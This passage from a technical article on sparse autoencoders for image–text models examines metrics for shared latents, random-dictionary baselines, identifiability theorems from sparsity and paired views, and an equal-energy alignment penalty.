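$$\rho = \frac{\sum_{i \text{ or } j \text{ bimodal}} B_{ij}}{\sum_{i \text{ and } j \text{ unimodal}} B_{ij}}.$$

A value above 1 means that links involving at least one bimodal latent outweigh links between unimodal latents. A link between an image-only latent and a bimodal latent therefore counts in full towards the numerator.

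A single constant latent can dominate $\rho$. Suppose ten concepts are all split, each present at strength 1 in 2 per cent of pairs, with a similarity of 0.58 between its image and text directions. All other pairs of directions are perpendicular. The ten links add up to $10 \times 0.02 \times 0.58 = 0.116$, and $\rho$ is 0 because there are no bimodal latents. Adding a latent that is always on at strength 1 adds 1 to the numerator and raises $\rho$ to 8.6. Randomly reassigning captions to images would then weaken the real links fiftyfold but leave the constant latent unchanged, so $\rho$ would rise to about 430. Subtracting each latent's average activation before multiplying would remove the problem. Dhimoïla and colleagues found constant latents when they made their alignment penalty too strong, and they chose its weight to avoid them.

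The functional and distributional agreement (FDA) compares images and captions as two populations. It treats the image energies, scaled to sum to 1, as piles of earth at the latents' directions, and the text energies as holes to fill. Moving earth from latent $i$ to latent $j$ costs $1 - d_i \cdot d_j$ per unit. If $\Gamma_{ij}$ is the amount moved under the cheapest plan and $c$ is the total cost, then

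$$\text{FDA} = \frac{\alpha/\varepsilon}{\big((1-c)-\alpha\big)/(1-\varepsilon)}, \qquad \alpha = \sum_{i \text{ or } j \text{ bimodal}} \Gamma_{ij}\,(d_i \cdot d_j),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of energy in bimodal latents. The top of the fraction is the alignment per unit of energy from bimodal latents, and the bottom is the same for unimodal ones.

A latent with the same scaled energy in both modalities can be matched entirely to itself, whatever it responds to. Suppose half of all energy belongs to a latent that is active on badly cropped images and on captions with an unrelated quirk of phrasing. The other half belongs to image-only and text-only latents whose directions have a similarity of 0.1. The alignment per unit of energy is 1 for the bimodal half and 0.1 for the unimodal half, so the FDA is 10 even though there is no shared concept. Reducing the similarity from 0.1 to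 0.01 would raise the FDA to 100, so very small changes in the denominator can produce large differences in the FDA.

The last of the four is an intervention. One rebuilds the embeddings from their codes, with and without the unimodal latents, and compares how often each image or caption finds its partner in a batch of 256 pairs:

$$\delta_{r@1} = \text{recall@1}(\text{all latents}) - \text{recall@1}(\text{bimodal latents only}).$$

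A $\delta_{r@1}$ near 0 suggests that the unimodal latents weren't needed for matching. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it measures the effect of removing them. But $\delta_{r@1}$ is also 0 if every latent counts as bimodal, since there is nothing to remove, and close to 0 if the full reconstruction is so poor that retrieval was already failing.

These measures don't always agree on which SAE is better. In one comparison on CLIP by Dhimoïla and colleagues, their aligned SAE did better than a standard TopK SAE on $\rho$ (4.23 against 1.98) and $p_{\text{acc}}$ (0.92 against 0.88), but TopK did better on FDA (8.77 against 4.56) and lost less recall without its unimodal latents (0.05 against 0.12). Reporting only two of the four measures could therefore favor either SAE, depending on which two were chosen.

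The modality score, $p_{\text{acc}}$ and FDA depend only on energies, directions and the two sets of embeddings, not on which caption belongs to which image. Their values for a trained SAE would be the same if every caption were attached to the wrong image. We can therefore use them to check whether a dictionary is balanced between modalities, but not whether a latent responds to the same thing in a photograph and in its caption.

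### Coherence according to another model

A shared latent should be active on inputs that have something in common. Pach and colleagues proposed a monosemanticity score that uses a separate encoder to measure how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another. One can also compute the score for text, but a fully split dictionary, with a coherent image latent and a separate coherent text latent for every concept, could score well on both.

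Kaushik and colleagues therefore extended the idea to pairs of modalities. Their multimodal monosemanticity score (MMS) takes all images and captions that activate a latent, with activations $a_i$ and $b_j$, and averages their similarities $S_{ij}$ under a separate encoder. Each combination is weighted by the product of its activations:

$$\text{MMS} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} |a_i b_j|\, S_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} |a_i b_j|}.$$

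Say that a latent is active on two images, at strengths 1 and 0.5, and on two captions, at strengths 0.8 and 0.2.

| | Caption 1 (0.8) | Caption 2 (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 (1.0) | weight 0.8, similarity 0.30 | weight 0.2, similarity 0.20 |
| Image 2 (0.5) | weight 0.4, similarity 0.25 | weight 0.1, similarity 0.10 |

The weights add up to 1.5 and the weighted similarities to 0.39, so the MMS is 0.26. A plain average of the four similarities would be 0.21, and the MMS is higher because the strongest activations are on the most similar inputs. If a latent is never active on one of the modalities, its MMS is 0.

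Dividing by the sum of the weights removes any information about how active the latent is in each modality. If a latent is active on 900 dog photographs and, very weakly, on one dog caption, all the weights involve that caption, and the MMS could be as high as for a latent that is active on every dog caption. The score can also be high for latents that are far too narrow. A latent that is active only on one image and its caption gets the similarity of that pair, which in the example would be 0.30, higher than the 0.26 of the broader latent.

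The reliability of the result also depends on the quality of the separate encoder. Kaushik and colleagues used a smaller CLIP model to evaluate latents from another CLIP model. Two models trained in the same way are likely to share some weaknesses, so a latent that mixes two concepts could look coherent because both models place those concepts close together.

In *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) show how much such judgements can depend on the settings. They studied an SAE on LLaVA-NeXT, a model that generates text from images. For each latent, a larger model described what the most activating images had in common and, separately, what the most activating texts had in common. The latent counted as multimodal if two external encoders, CLIP and ALIGN, both gave the two descriptions a similarity above a threshold they chose.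 Of 249 latents, 223 (90 per cent) passed at a threshold of 0.7, 132 (53 per cent) at 0.8 and 23 (9 per cent) at 0.9. They also found that blacking out the irrelevant parts of an image made the encoders less reliable at comparing images with descriptions, so they blurred those parts instead.

### Retrieval and classification with codes

Another approach is to use the codes for a task that requires matching images and text. For retrieval, one ranks captions by the cosine similarity between their codes and an image's code, or ranks images for a given caption in the same way. For zero-shot classification, one writes a short description of each class and picks the class whose description has the code most similar to the image's. In a fully split dictionary, every image–text similarity is 0, so neither task is possible. Kaushik and colleagues call this a proxy for how much alignment remains in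 the codes, and don't recommend using the codes as embeddings.

Retrieval on codes depends partly on how the latents are numbered, as *Same Concept, Different Directions* shows. The paper trained one SAE on images and another on text. When it used their codes for retrieval, the correct caption came first for 0.0 per cent of COCO images. Renumbering the text latents to match the image latents they co-activated with raised this to 16.0 per cent. The renumbering changed no direction or activation strength, so the latents represented concepts no better than before.

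High retrieval scores don't require latents that correspond to concepts either. In the comparison by Kaushik and colleagues, the original CLIP embeddings classify ImageNet images with 69 per cent accuracy, while the codes of a standard TopK SAE reach 30 per cent. No one claims that the individual coordinates of a CLIP embedding are concepts, but the embeddings work because the image and text encoders use the coordinates in the same way. An SAE whose latents were all mixtures of several concepts could do well for the same reason.

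Steering comes closer to testing individual latents. For each of COCO's 80 object categories, *Same Concept, Different Directions* finds the text latent whose activation differs most between captions that mention the object and captions that don't. It then adds the image direction with the same index to the embeddings of 100 images without the object, and checks whether the nearest images now contain the object. This test can fail if the text latent for *dog* is paired with the wrong image direction, even if the dictionary does well on average. But a direction that combines *dog* with *leash* would probably still retrieve many images of dogs, so success doesn't show that the latent represents *dog* alone.

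### Agreement between training runs

If there is one true set of concepts, SAEs trained from different random starting points should all find it. Dhimoïla and colleagues measure stability as the average distance between the dictionaries from such runs, where lower is better. If two dictionaries differ, at least one must be wrong, but agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right, because every run has the same training objective and can arrive at the same wrong answer. In the dictionaries of Papadimitriou and colleagues, the stable high-energy latents were mostly unimodal, so the runs largely agreed on a split between image and text latents.

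Stability can also conflict with the other measures. Dhimoïla and colleagues trained six types of SAE on CLIP with 20 active latents. The oldest type, which uses a simple ReLU cut-off, was the most stable, with a distance of 0.07, but it had the worst reconstruction and a $\rho$ of only 0.46. Adding the alignment penalty to their matching-pursuit SAE raised $\rho$ but made the dictionary less stable, increasing the distance from 0.15 to 0.22.

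### Comparison with random dictionaries

These scores mean little without a bad dictionary's scores for comparison. Korznikov and colleagues made such a comparison on language models by training SAEs with some parts fixed at or kept near random values. In the first version, the decoder directions stayed random while the rest of the SAE learned. In the second, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third fixed the encoder weights at random values, so the SAE could learn only the activation thresholds and the decoder. If the standard scores reflect learned concepts, fully trained SAEs should score much higher than these versions.

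They didn't. The comparison covered four common tests, some of them from SAEBench, a public suite of benchmarks for SAEs.

| Test | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability (can a language model describe when a latent is active?) | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing (can a few latents identify a known concept?) | 0.69 | 0.72 |
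| Causal editing (can changing latents alter one fact and leave others alone?) | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These baselines are only partly random. In the second version, a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting point, so it can move a long way towards a real concept. When the decoder is fixed, the encoder can still learn when each latent should be active. A score of 0.90 on automated interpretability is therefore weak evidence for the learned directions, since directions held near random values get 0.87, but the results don't show that trained SAEs have learned nothing.

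Random directions could easily score well on the measures for shared concepts. Two embeddings that are close together have similar dot products with almost any direction, so codes from random directions should probably support some retrieval between images and text, especially after centring. A new method's retrieval score would be more convincing if reported alongside that of an SAE trained the same way but with a fixed random decoder.

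For methods that learn from image–caption pairs, an even more direct control is to train the same SAE, with the same penalty, on pairs whose captions have been shuffled. Shuffling would remove only the information about which image and caption describe the same scene, leaving the embeddings, the energies and the pressure to use latents in both modalities unchanged. Any score that remained after shuffling could not have come from co-occurrence.

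## What can paired data guarantee in theory?

Concepts are identifiable if the data and stated assumptions allow only one set of concepts, apart from harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling the latents. Without identifiability, two SAEs can describe the same embeddings equally well with different concepts, and more data of the same kind won't settle which is right. Some theorems derive identifiability from sparsity, and others derive it from two views of each scene. An image–text SAE probably needs both, because pairing can isolate the content an image and its caption share without showing how to divide that content into concepts.

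### Different seeds, different concepts

Ordinary SAEs often learn different latents from the same data. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order but different random starting weights. Each SAE had about 32,000 latents. They matched the latents one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

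Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one SAE had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. For example, one SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and a second SAE had nothing like it.

Results for vision models are harder to compare. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) matched the directions of TopK SAEs trained on the image model DINOv2 in *Archetypal SAE* and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.5. They interpret this, as a first approximation, as half the concepts reappearing when the seed changes and half being new, though the average would be the same if every direction were off by 60 degrees. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) report 0.84 for TopK SAEs on the same family of models in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. Choi, Lim and colleagues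 (2026) point out in *Beyond SAEs* that such studies use different dictionary sizes, sparsity levels and training procedures.

Training runs with different seeds can produce different dictionaries because several dictionaries fit equally well, or because one dictionary is best and training often misses it. Identifiability theorems address only the first cause. A synthetic experiment by Choi and colleagues shows how much the second can matter. They generated 768-dimensional data from random directions, with about 60 active per input. A TopK SAE matched the true directions with an average similarity of 0.98 when there were 3,072 of them, but only 0.18 when there were 12,288. Their own method, which solves for each input's code separately instead of using a one-pass encoder, recovered both dictionaries almost perfectly, so the data contained enough information to find the larger one.

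Across 16 settings of this kind, methods whose runs agreed more also tended to be closer to the true dictionary, with a correlation of 0.90. This suggests that agreement between seeds is useful evidence of recovery. But the data had only one modality, so the correlation may not hold where a split between image and text latents is possible.

### When sparsity fixes the dictionary

If codes didn't have to be sparse, no amount of data could identify a dictionary. For any invertible matrix $M$,

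$$x = Da = (DM^{-1})(Ma),$$

so the dictionary $DM^{-1}$ with codes $Ma$ fits exactly as well as $D$ with codes $a$. Sparsity helps because most choices of $M$ turn a code with a few nonzero entries into one with many.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, give conditions under which sparse data determine the dictionary that produced them. Their main assumption, the spark condition, is that two different codes with at most $k$ nonzero entries never produce the same vector. Suppose a dictionary of $m$ directions satisfies this condition and produces enough varied data. Then any dictionary of $m$ directions that reconstructs the data exactly, with at most $k$ active per input, must match the original up to order and scale. The theorem assumes nothing else about the second dictionary, so it applies to any learning method that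 reconstructs the data within these limits.

The proof starts with many inputs that have the same active set in the first dictionary. The second dictionary has a limited number of possible active sets, so if there are enough inputs, at least $k$ of them must also share an active set in the second. Those inputs span the same $k$-dimensional space in both dictionaries. Repeating this for every active set matches all the spaces between the two dictionaries, and a lemma then shows that the individual directions must match too.

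One version of the theorem uses $k+1$ random codes for every possible set of $k$ active latents. For 4,096 latents with 20 active, that is about $10^{55}$ inputs, whereas Papadimitriou and colleagues used 600,000 embeddings. The theorem's number is sufficient rather than necessary, and the synthetic results above suggest that far less data can be enough in practice.

*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) allows for noise and shows that not every active set has to appear. It is enough that the active sets containing each concept have only that concept in common, and that there is some regularity in how often concepts appear. For example, if nine concepts are arranged in a three-by-three grid and the only active sets in the data are the three rows and three columns, each concept is the single overlap of one row and one column.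 These six active sets are then enough, instead of all 84 possible sets of three.

The result also covers learned dictionaries that are somewhat too large, but the guarantee weakens with each extra direction. In the grid, two extra directions reduce the number of concepts guaranteed to be recovered from nine to seven. Once the learned dictionary has twice as many directions as the true one, just enough for an SAE to learn every concept once for images and once for text, the theorem guarantees nothing if inputs contain several concepts.

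Even with a dictionary of the right size, the unique sparse solution may not be the one we want. In the earlier toy case, {*dog + image*, *dog + text*} reconstructs every dog photograph and dog caption with one active latent each. Hillar and Sommer's theorem applies here and guarantees that no other pair of directions can do the same. So sparsity on a mixed collection of images and captions can make the split dictionary identifiable.

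### Matching active sets and intersecting them

Nelson and colleagues apply this style of argument to SAEs. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if two independent training runs on unlimited data must produce nearly the same directions and codes, up to the order and sign of the latents. This is weaker than recovering the true concepts, but researchers can check it without knowing what those concepts are.

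Agreement on directions doesn't ensure agreement on codes. Take a plane with two perpendicular directions, and add two more directions in the same plane. Either pair can reconstruct any point in the plane exactly, so two encoders with the same dictionary and the same error can have different active latents. To exclude such cases, the main theorem of Nelson and colleagues makes four assumptions about both SAEs:

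- *Distinct directions.* For the combined active set $S$ of any two inputs, $(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|D_S z\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$ for every code $z$ on $S$, with $\delta < 1$. At $\delta = 0$ the directions in $S$ are perpendicular, and a larger $\delta$ allows more overlap.
- *Varied company.* For every latent, there are two inputs whose active sets have only that latent in common.
- *Varied amounts.* For each active set, the activations fill a region with positive volume, so they can't always rise and fall in fixed proportion.
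- *Small errors.* The reconstruction error stays below a strict limit on every input, and the embeddings are bounded.

The proof first matches active sets. If $k$ sufficiently varied inputs use set $S$ in the first SAE and set $T$ in the second, $S$ and $T$ must span nearly the same space because they reconstruct the same inputs. The proof then intersects the matched sets to match individual latents. Suppose the active sets {*red*, *car*} and {*red*, *dog*} in the first SAE match {12, 40} and {12, 91} in the second. The first two sets share only *red*, and the other two share only 12, so latent 12 must be *red*. The distinct-directions assumption ensures that the matched sets overlap in exactly one latent. Repeating this step for every latent matches the whole dictionary, and the codes then follow from the dictionary.

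Nelson and colleagues found an error in their original third assumption when they formalised the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They corrected the assumption, but the Lean proof doesn't cover the step that derives the varied inputs from it.

The theorem requires much smaller errors than SAEs currently achieve. With 40 active latents, perpendicular directions and codes of length about 1, the formula in the proof requires an error vector shorter than about 0.007 on every input. In the experiments on Pythia and DINOv2, the squared errors were 0.15 to 0.24 for inputs of length 1, or typical error lengths of 0.4 to 0.5. Such bounds are usually pessimistic, so SAEs with larger errors may well agree, but the theorem can't explain that agreement.

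In experiments on synthetic data, an SAE with a multi-step encoder and a penalty for overlapping directions learned almost the same dictionary each time, with an average similarity of 0.999 between runs, compared with 0.61 for TopK. On Pythia and DINOv2, the same SAE had the lowest reconstruction error but the least agreement between runs on which latents were active. The two runs shared 36 to 38 per cent of their active latents after matching, compared with 40 to 52 per cent for TopK. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem is optimisation.

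None of this requires the latents to be shared between images and text. Suppose every concept has an image direction and a text direction with a similarity of 0.58, the figure measured for baseball, and all other pairs of directions are perpendicular. A fully split dictionary then satisfies the first assumption with $\delta = 0.58$, and photographs and captions can separately provide the required variety in which concepts occur together and in what amounts. Two runs could agree perfectly on this dictionary even though no image latent would be active on any caption. Nelson and colleagues tested models that handle only text or only images, where the question of sharing latents between the two doesn't arise.

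### What a second view adds

Research on identifiability from several views began with a harder problem, in which an unknown nonlinear process turns the hidden factors into data. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove that independent factors can't be recovered in this setting from unlabelled data without further assumptions. Two or more continuously distributed factors can be mixed in infinitely many ways that make each new factor depend on all the old ones but leave the overall distribution unchanged.

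In the simplest example, two independent, normally distributed factors have equal variance, and rotating them by 45 degrees produces two new factors that are also independent and normally distributed. For other distributions, one can stretch each factor until it is normal, rotate, and undo the stretching. If the factors were *size* and *brightness*, an encoder could return two mixtures of them, and no one could detect this from any statistic of the data.

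The theorem covers only factors with a probability density, so it excludes concepts that are exactly zero on most inputs. But the difficulty remains for sparse concepts, because a nonlinear encoder could still mix the amounts of *red* and *car* in scenes that contain both. The uniqueness results for sparse dictionaries avoid this problem by assuming that the data are linear sums of fixed directions.

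A second view can remove the ambiguity even when the process is nonlinear. Gresele, Rubenstein and colleagues (2019), in *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem*, consider two observations of the same independent factors $s_1, \dots, s_D$:

$$x_1 = f_1(s), \qquad x_2 = f_2(g(s, n)).$$

The functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ are unknown, smooth and invertible, and $g$ adds noise to each factor separately. One trains a classifier to distinguish true pairs $(x_1, x_2)$ from mismatched ones, using a score of the form

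$$r(x_1, x_2) = \sum_i \psi_i\big(h_i(x_1),\, x_2\big).$$

With unlimited data and a flexible enough classifier, each $h_i$ recovers one factor, up to an invertible change of scale. For example, the coordinate for *red* might be a nonlinear function of the amount of red, but it won't depend on *car*. A variant that treats both views symmetrically also ensures that coordinate $i$ represents the same factor in both. If both views are noisy, this variant recovers each view's noisy version of the factors.

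This conclusion is much stronger than those of most results on paired data, and it depends on the noise. The noise affects each factor separately, so the true factors are the coordinates in which the relationship between the views separates into independent parts. The noise must also vary in a sufficiently rich way, a condition that Gresele and colleagues call sufficiently distinct views. Gaussian noise of constant size fails this condition when there are two or more factors, for much the same reason that a rotation of normal factors can't be detected. The theorem also requires every factor to be present in both views, which is unrealistic for photographs and captions.

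Later work relaxed these requirements but reached weaker conclusions. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen et al., 2021) studies pairs made of an image and an altered copy, in which some factors (the content) stay fixed and others (the style) may change. It proves that training an encoder to give both members of a pair the same representation, while keeping the representations of different images spread out, recovers the content as a block. The representation is then an invertible function of all the content factors together and does not depend on style, but it may still mix the content factors with one another.

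*Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer et al., 2023) studies a setting closer to image–caption pairs, in which each modality has its own generating process and can have private factors, such as camera noise or phrasing. Contrastive training again recovers the shared content as a block. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao et al., 2024) extends the result to any number of views, each of which depends on only some of the factors, and shows how to recover the block common to any chosen set of views.

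With enough different views, one can intersect these blocks much as Nelson and colleagues intersect active sets. If one set of views shares *red* and *car* and another shares *red* and *dog*, their overlap isolates *red*. A dataset with one image and one caption per scene gives only a single shared block, containing every concept the two have in common.

### Why pairing can't separate concepts within the block

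Let $z$ be the part of an image's code that concerns the shared concepts, and $w$ the same part of its caption's code. Now rotate both with the same matrix $R$. Rotations preserve inner products:

$$(Rz)\cdot(Rw) = z^\top R^\top R\, w = z \cdot w.$$

Applying $R$ to the codes also preserves their lengths and the similarities between mismatched images and captions. A contrastive loss computed on these codes would therefore not change, nor would the penalty that Dhimoïla and colleagues use to encourage similarity between paired codes. Replacing the decoder $D$ with $DR^\top$ keeps the reconstruction the same too, because $Dz = (DR^\top)(Rz)$.

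Take the two concepts *red* and *car*, and rotate by 45 degrees. The new coordinates are

$$u = \frac{\textit{red} + \textit{car}}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{\textit{red} - \textit{car}}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Suppose an image has the code $(1, 0)$ and its caption has the code $(0.8, 0.1)$. Their inner product is 0.8. After the rotation, the codes are about $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.64, 0.49)$, and the inner product is still 0.8. The pairing therefore gives no reason to prefer *red* and *car* over the two mixtures.

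The method of Gresele and colleagues avoids this problem because each coordinate has its own flexible function $\psi_i$. An inner product is also a sum over coordinates, but it uses multiplication for every $\psi_i$, so rotating the coordinates does not change the sum.

Equal energy has a similar weakness. Let $M_{\text{img}} = \mathbb{E}[zz^\top]$ and $M_{\text{txt}} = \mathbb{E}[ww^\top]$ be the second-moment matrices, which contain the energy of each latent on the diagonal and the average product of each pair of latents elsewhere. For a mixture with weights $a$,

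$$\mathbb{E}[(a\cdot z)^2] = a^\top M_{\text{img}}\, a, \qquad \mathbb{E}[(a\cdot w)^2] = a^\top M_{\text{txt}}\, a.$$

If the two matrices are equal, every linear mixture of shared concepts has equal energy in images and text. In the generative model of Dhimoïla and colleagues, the same concept vector produces both the image and the caption, so perfectly recovered shared codes would be identical, and so would the matrices. In that ideal case, equal energy can distinguish shared information from modality-specific information, but not *red* from a mixture of *red* and *car*.

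The matrices could differ even if each individual concept has equal energy in both modalities. Suppose *red* and *car* both have energy 1 in each modality, but their average product is 0.5 in images and 0.2 in captions. The mixture $u$ then has energy 1.5 in images and 1.2 in captions, so an equal-energy rule would reject it. But the rule only helps when images and captions combine concepts differently, and one would hardly want to rely on that.

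Sparsity can break the tie. If an image contains *red* but no *car*, its original code has one active latent and its rotated code has two. If it contains both in equal amounts, the original code has two and the rotated code has one. With unequal amounts, both codes have two. The original code is therefore sparser on average if scenes with only one of the two concepts are more common than equal mixtures. Requiring nonnegative activations also helps, because $v$ is negative whenever an image contains more *car* than *red*. The matching-pursuit SAE of Dhimoïla and colleagues allows negative activations, so it lacks this safeguard.

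*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) finds that latents in ordinary SAEs can change from seed to seed and still reflect a reproducible low-dimensional space. In the paper's synthetic model, SAEs recover this space reliably but divide it into latents differently in each run. A shared block could behave the same way, with every run recovering what images and captions have in common but dividing it into different individual concepts.

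### Combining pairs with sparsity

Under ideal conditions, pairing and sparsity together do give a guarantee. Suppose that each concept has an image direction $\phi_i$ and a text direction $\psi_i$, and that an image and its caption contain the same concepts in the same amounts. One can stack the two embeddings into a single longer vector:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix} = \sum_i z_i \begin{pmatrix} \phi_i \\ \psi_i \end{pmatrix}.$$

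Recovering the stacked directions is an ordinary sparse dictionary problem, so Hillar and Sommer's theorem applies directly. If the directions satisfy the spark condition and the data are varied enough, the solution is unique up to order and scale. This solution recovers each concept separately, with its image and text directions matched, even if those directions are far apart.

Stacking works because it shifts the advantage from the split dictionary to the shared one. To represent a dog in a stacked pair, the split dictionary needs both of its *dog* latents at once, while the shared dictionary needs only one. Concepts found in only one modality can also be represented, using directions with zeros in the other modality's half. But if a caption doesn't mention the dog in its image, that pair needs an image-only *dog* direction, and the one-to-one match between concepts and latents starts to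 fail.

This argument applies to exact solutions that have the right number of directions and give each latent two decoder directions, one per modality. The SAEs in earlier sections have one decoder direction per latent and substantial reconstruction error. The number of true concepts is also unknown, and these SAEs must encode an image without seeing its caption. The theory specific to them proves less. Kaushik and colleagues show that a better-aligned dictionary exists, but not that it contains the right concepts. The theorems in *Same Concept, Different Directions* assume that almost every input has at most one concept, which leaves nothing to disentangle in those inputs. Dhimoïla and colleagues propose equal energy as a principle for choosing among solutions and support it with experiments on synthetic data.

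None of these works proves that training an SAE on real image–caption pairs recovers the shared concepts one by one. Such a proof would need to cover captions with missing words and an oversized dictionary, and show that training finds the right solution when one exists. Experiments by Choi and colleagues suggest that the last requirement may be the hardest to meet, since their SAEs missed dictionaries that another method could recover from the same data.

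## How does the equal-energy penalty work, and what did it find?

No theorem guarantees that an SAE will recover shared concepts from real image–caption pairs, so Dhimoïla and colleagues add a loss term that favors shared latents during training, then test the resulting dictionary. They justify the term by assuming that a shared concept has the same average energy, or strength, in images and in text. But the term rewards similar codes within each pair, which is a different requirement.

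### The Iso-Energy Assumption

Their generative model has $K$ concepts. A scene is a vector $c$ of $K$ amounts, which vary independently of one another and are nearly all zero. One function turns $c$ into an image, and another turns the same $c$ into a caption:

$$x = g_{\text{img}}(c), \qquad y = g_{\text{txt}}(c).$$

Both functions are deterministic, smooth and locally invertible. Let $\psi$ be the model's encoder followed by the SAE. Ideally $\psi$ undoes the rendering, so that its $k$-th output is the amount of concept $k$, whether the input is the image or the caption. The Iso-Energy Assumption is that, for each latent $k$,

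$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{images}}\big[\psi_k(x)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{text}}\big[\psi_k(y)^2\big].$$

For an ideal $\psi$ this follows directly from the model, because both sides equal the average of $c_k^2$.

The formal definition covers every latent, but Dhimoïla and colleagues apply it only to shared concepts and let modality-specific latents have unequal energies. Strictly speaking, their generative model has no modality-specific concepts. If $g_{\text{txt}}$ is locally invertible, even a slight change in a photograph's cropping must change the caption. The model is therefore best read as describing only the shared part of a scene. It also assumes that concepts are independent, which is a simplification, since dogs and leashes tend to appear together.

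Checking equal energy doesn't require paired images and captions. A million images and a million unrelated captions would be enough, as long as both collections covered the same range of scenes. Dhimoïla and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the assumption narrows the possible solutions without matching individual images to captions.

### From equal energy to similar codes

The penalty does need pairs. For a batch of $b$ images with codes $z_i$ and captions with codes $w_i$, the training loss is

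$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} - \beta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\frac{z_i \cdot w_i}{\|z_i\|\,\|w_i\|}.$$

The first term is the ordinary reconstruction loss. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, lowers the loss as the average cosine similarity between each image's code and its caption's code increases. The SAE uses matching pursuit, which has no separate encoder weights, so the penalty can change the codes only by changing the dictionary's directions. The SAE trained with this loss is called the Aligned SAE.

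In the toy case from earlier, the split dictionary {*dog + image*, *dog + text*} gives a photograph and its caption a code similarity of 0. With the shared dictionary {*dog*, *image*, *text*}, the codes are $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 1)$, and their similarity is 0.5. The penalty therefore favours the shared dictionary, even though it uses an extra active latent per input. Raising the similarity to 1 would damage the reconstruction, because codes that point in the same direction produce reconstructions that do too, and the two embeddings point in different directions.

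The penalty does not reward every latent that satisfies the Iso-Energy Assumption. Suppose a latent is active at strength 1 on 2 per cent of images, all of dogs, and on 2 per cent of captions, all about cars. Its energy is 0.02 in both modalities, as the assumption requires. If no scene contains both a dog and a car, the latent is never active on both members of a pair, so it adds nothing to any $z_i \cdot w_i$. It also lowers similarity by increasing the codes' norms. For example, if an image and its caption share one latent at strength 1 and have no other active latents, their similarity is 1. Adding the dog-and-car latent to the image's code lowers this to 0.71.

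The penalty can also be at its minimum when the energies are unequal. It rescales every code to length 1, so if each caption's code were exactly twice its image's code, every similarity would be 1 even though the energies differed by a factor of four. This is less of a concern in practice, since the embeddings all have the same length and their codes tend to have similar lengths too. Dhimoïla and colleagues point out that the minimum of the penalty is consistent with equal energy. This is true of the rescaled codes, but many dictionaries with equal energy are far from that minimum.

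When the Aligned SAE does better than an ordinary one, the improvement may come from training on image–caption pairs, with equal energy as a side effect. Penalising differences in average energy while training on unpaired images and captions would test the equal-energy assumption by itself.

### Choosing the weight

The useful range for $\beta$ is narrow. In a sweep on CLIP, Dhimoïla and colleagues found almost no effect below $10^{-4}$. Above $10^{-3}$, the SAE consistently learned latents that were active on every input, which raise the similarity of all codes and carry no information. To choose $\beta$, they try values from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-1}$ and keep the largest one that lowers the explained variance ($R^2$) by less than 0.05. This rule gives a $\beta$ near $10^{-4}$, and they report no always-on latents at the settings it selects.

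At $\beta = 10^{-4}$, raising the average similarity from 0 to 1 would lower the loss by only 0.0001. Yet on CLIP the penalty increased the squared reconstruction error from 0.141 to 0.163, which is 220 times as much. If both quantities were on the same scale, this change would raise the total loss, so a well-trained SAE would not end up there. The training loss probably averages the squared error over the embedding's 512 coordinates, while the reported error sums it. The increase would then add only about 0.00004 to the loss, which the penalty could outweigh. If so, training with a summed error would require a $\beta$ of about 0.05 to get the same effect.

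### Tests with known concepts

Dhimoïla and colleagues first tested the penalty on synthetic embeddings built to have similarities like those of CLIP. Each embedding contains one strong direction specific to its modality and 19 shared concepts. An image and its caption always have the same 19, all at the same strength. They mainly varied the cosine similarity between a concept's image direction and its text direction. In one test this was 0.999, so the assumption held almost exactly. In the other it was only 0.1 above the average similarity of the image–caption pairs, and the true dictionary had separate image and text directions.

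The researchers trained a matching-pursuit SAE on each of the two datasets, with and without the penalty, using as many latents as there were true concepts. All four SAEs explained at least 99 per cent of the variance.

| Image and text directions | Penalty | Wasserstein distance (lower is better) | Matching accuracy (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical | No | 0.396 | 0.29 |
| Nearly identical | Yes | 0.184 | 0.52 |
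| Different | No | 0.197 | 0.83 |
| Different | Yes | 0.185 | 0.81 |

When shared directions existed, the ordinary SAE largely missed them despite near-perfect reconstruction, and the penalty helped a great deal. The penalty made almost no difference when there were none, so Dhimoïla and colleagues conclude that it doesn't create shared latents that aren't in the data.

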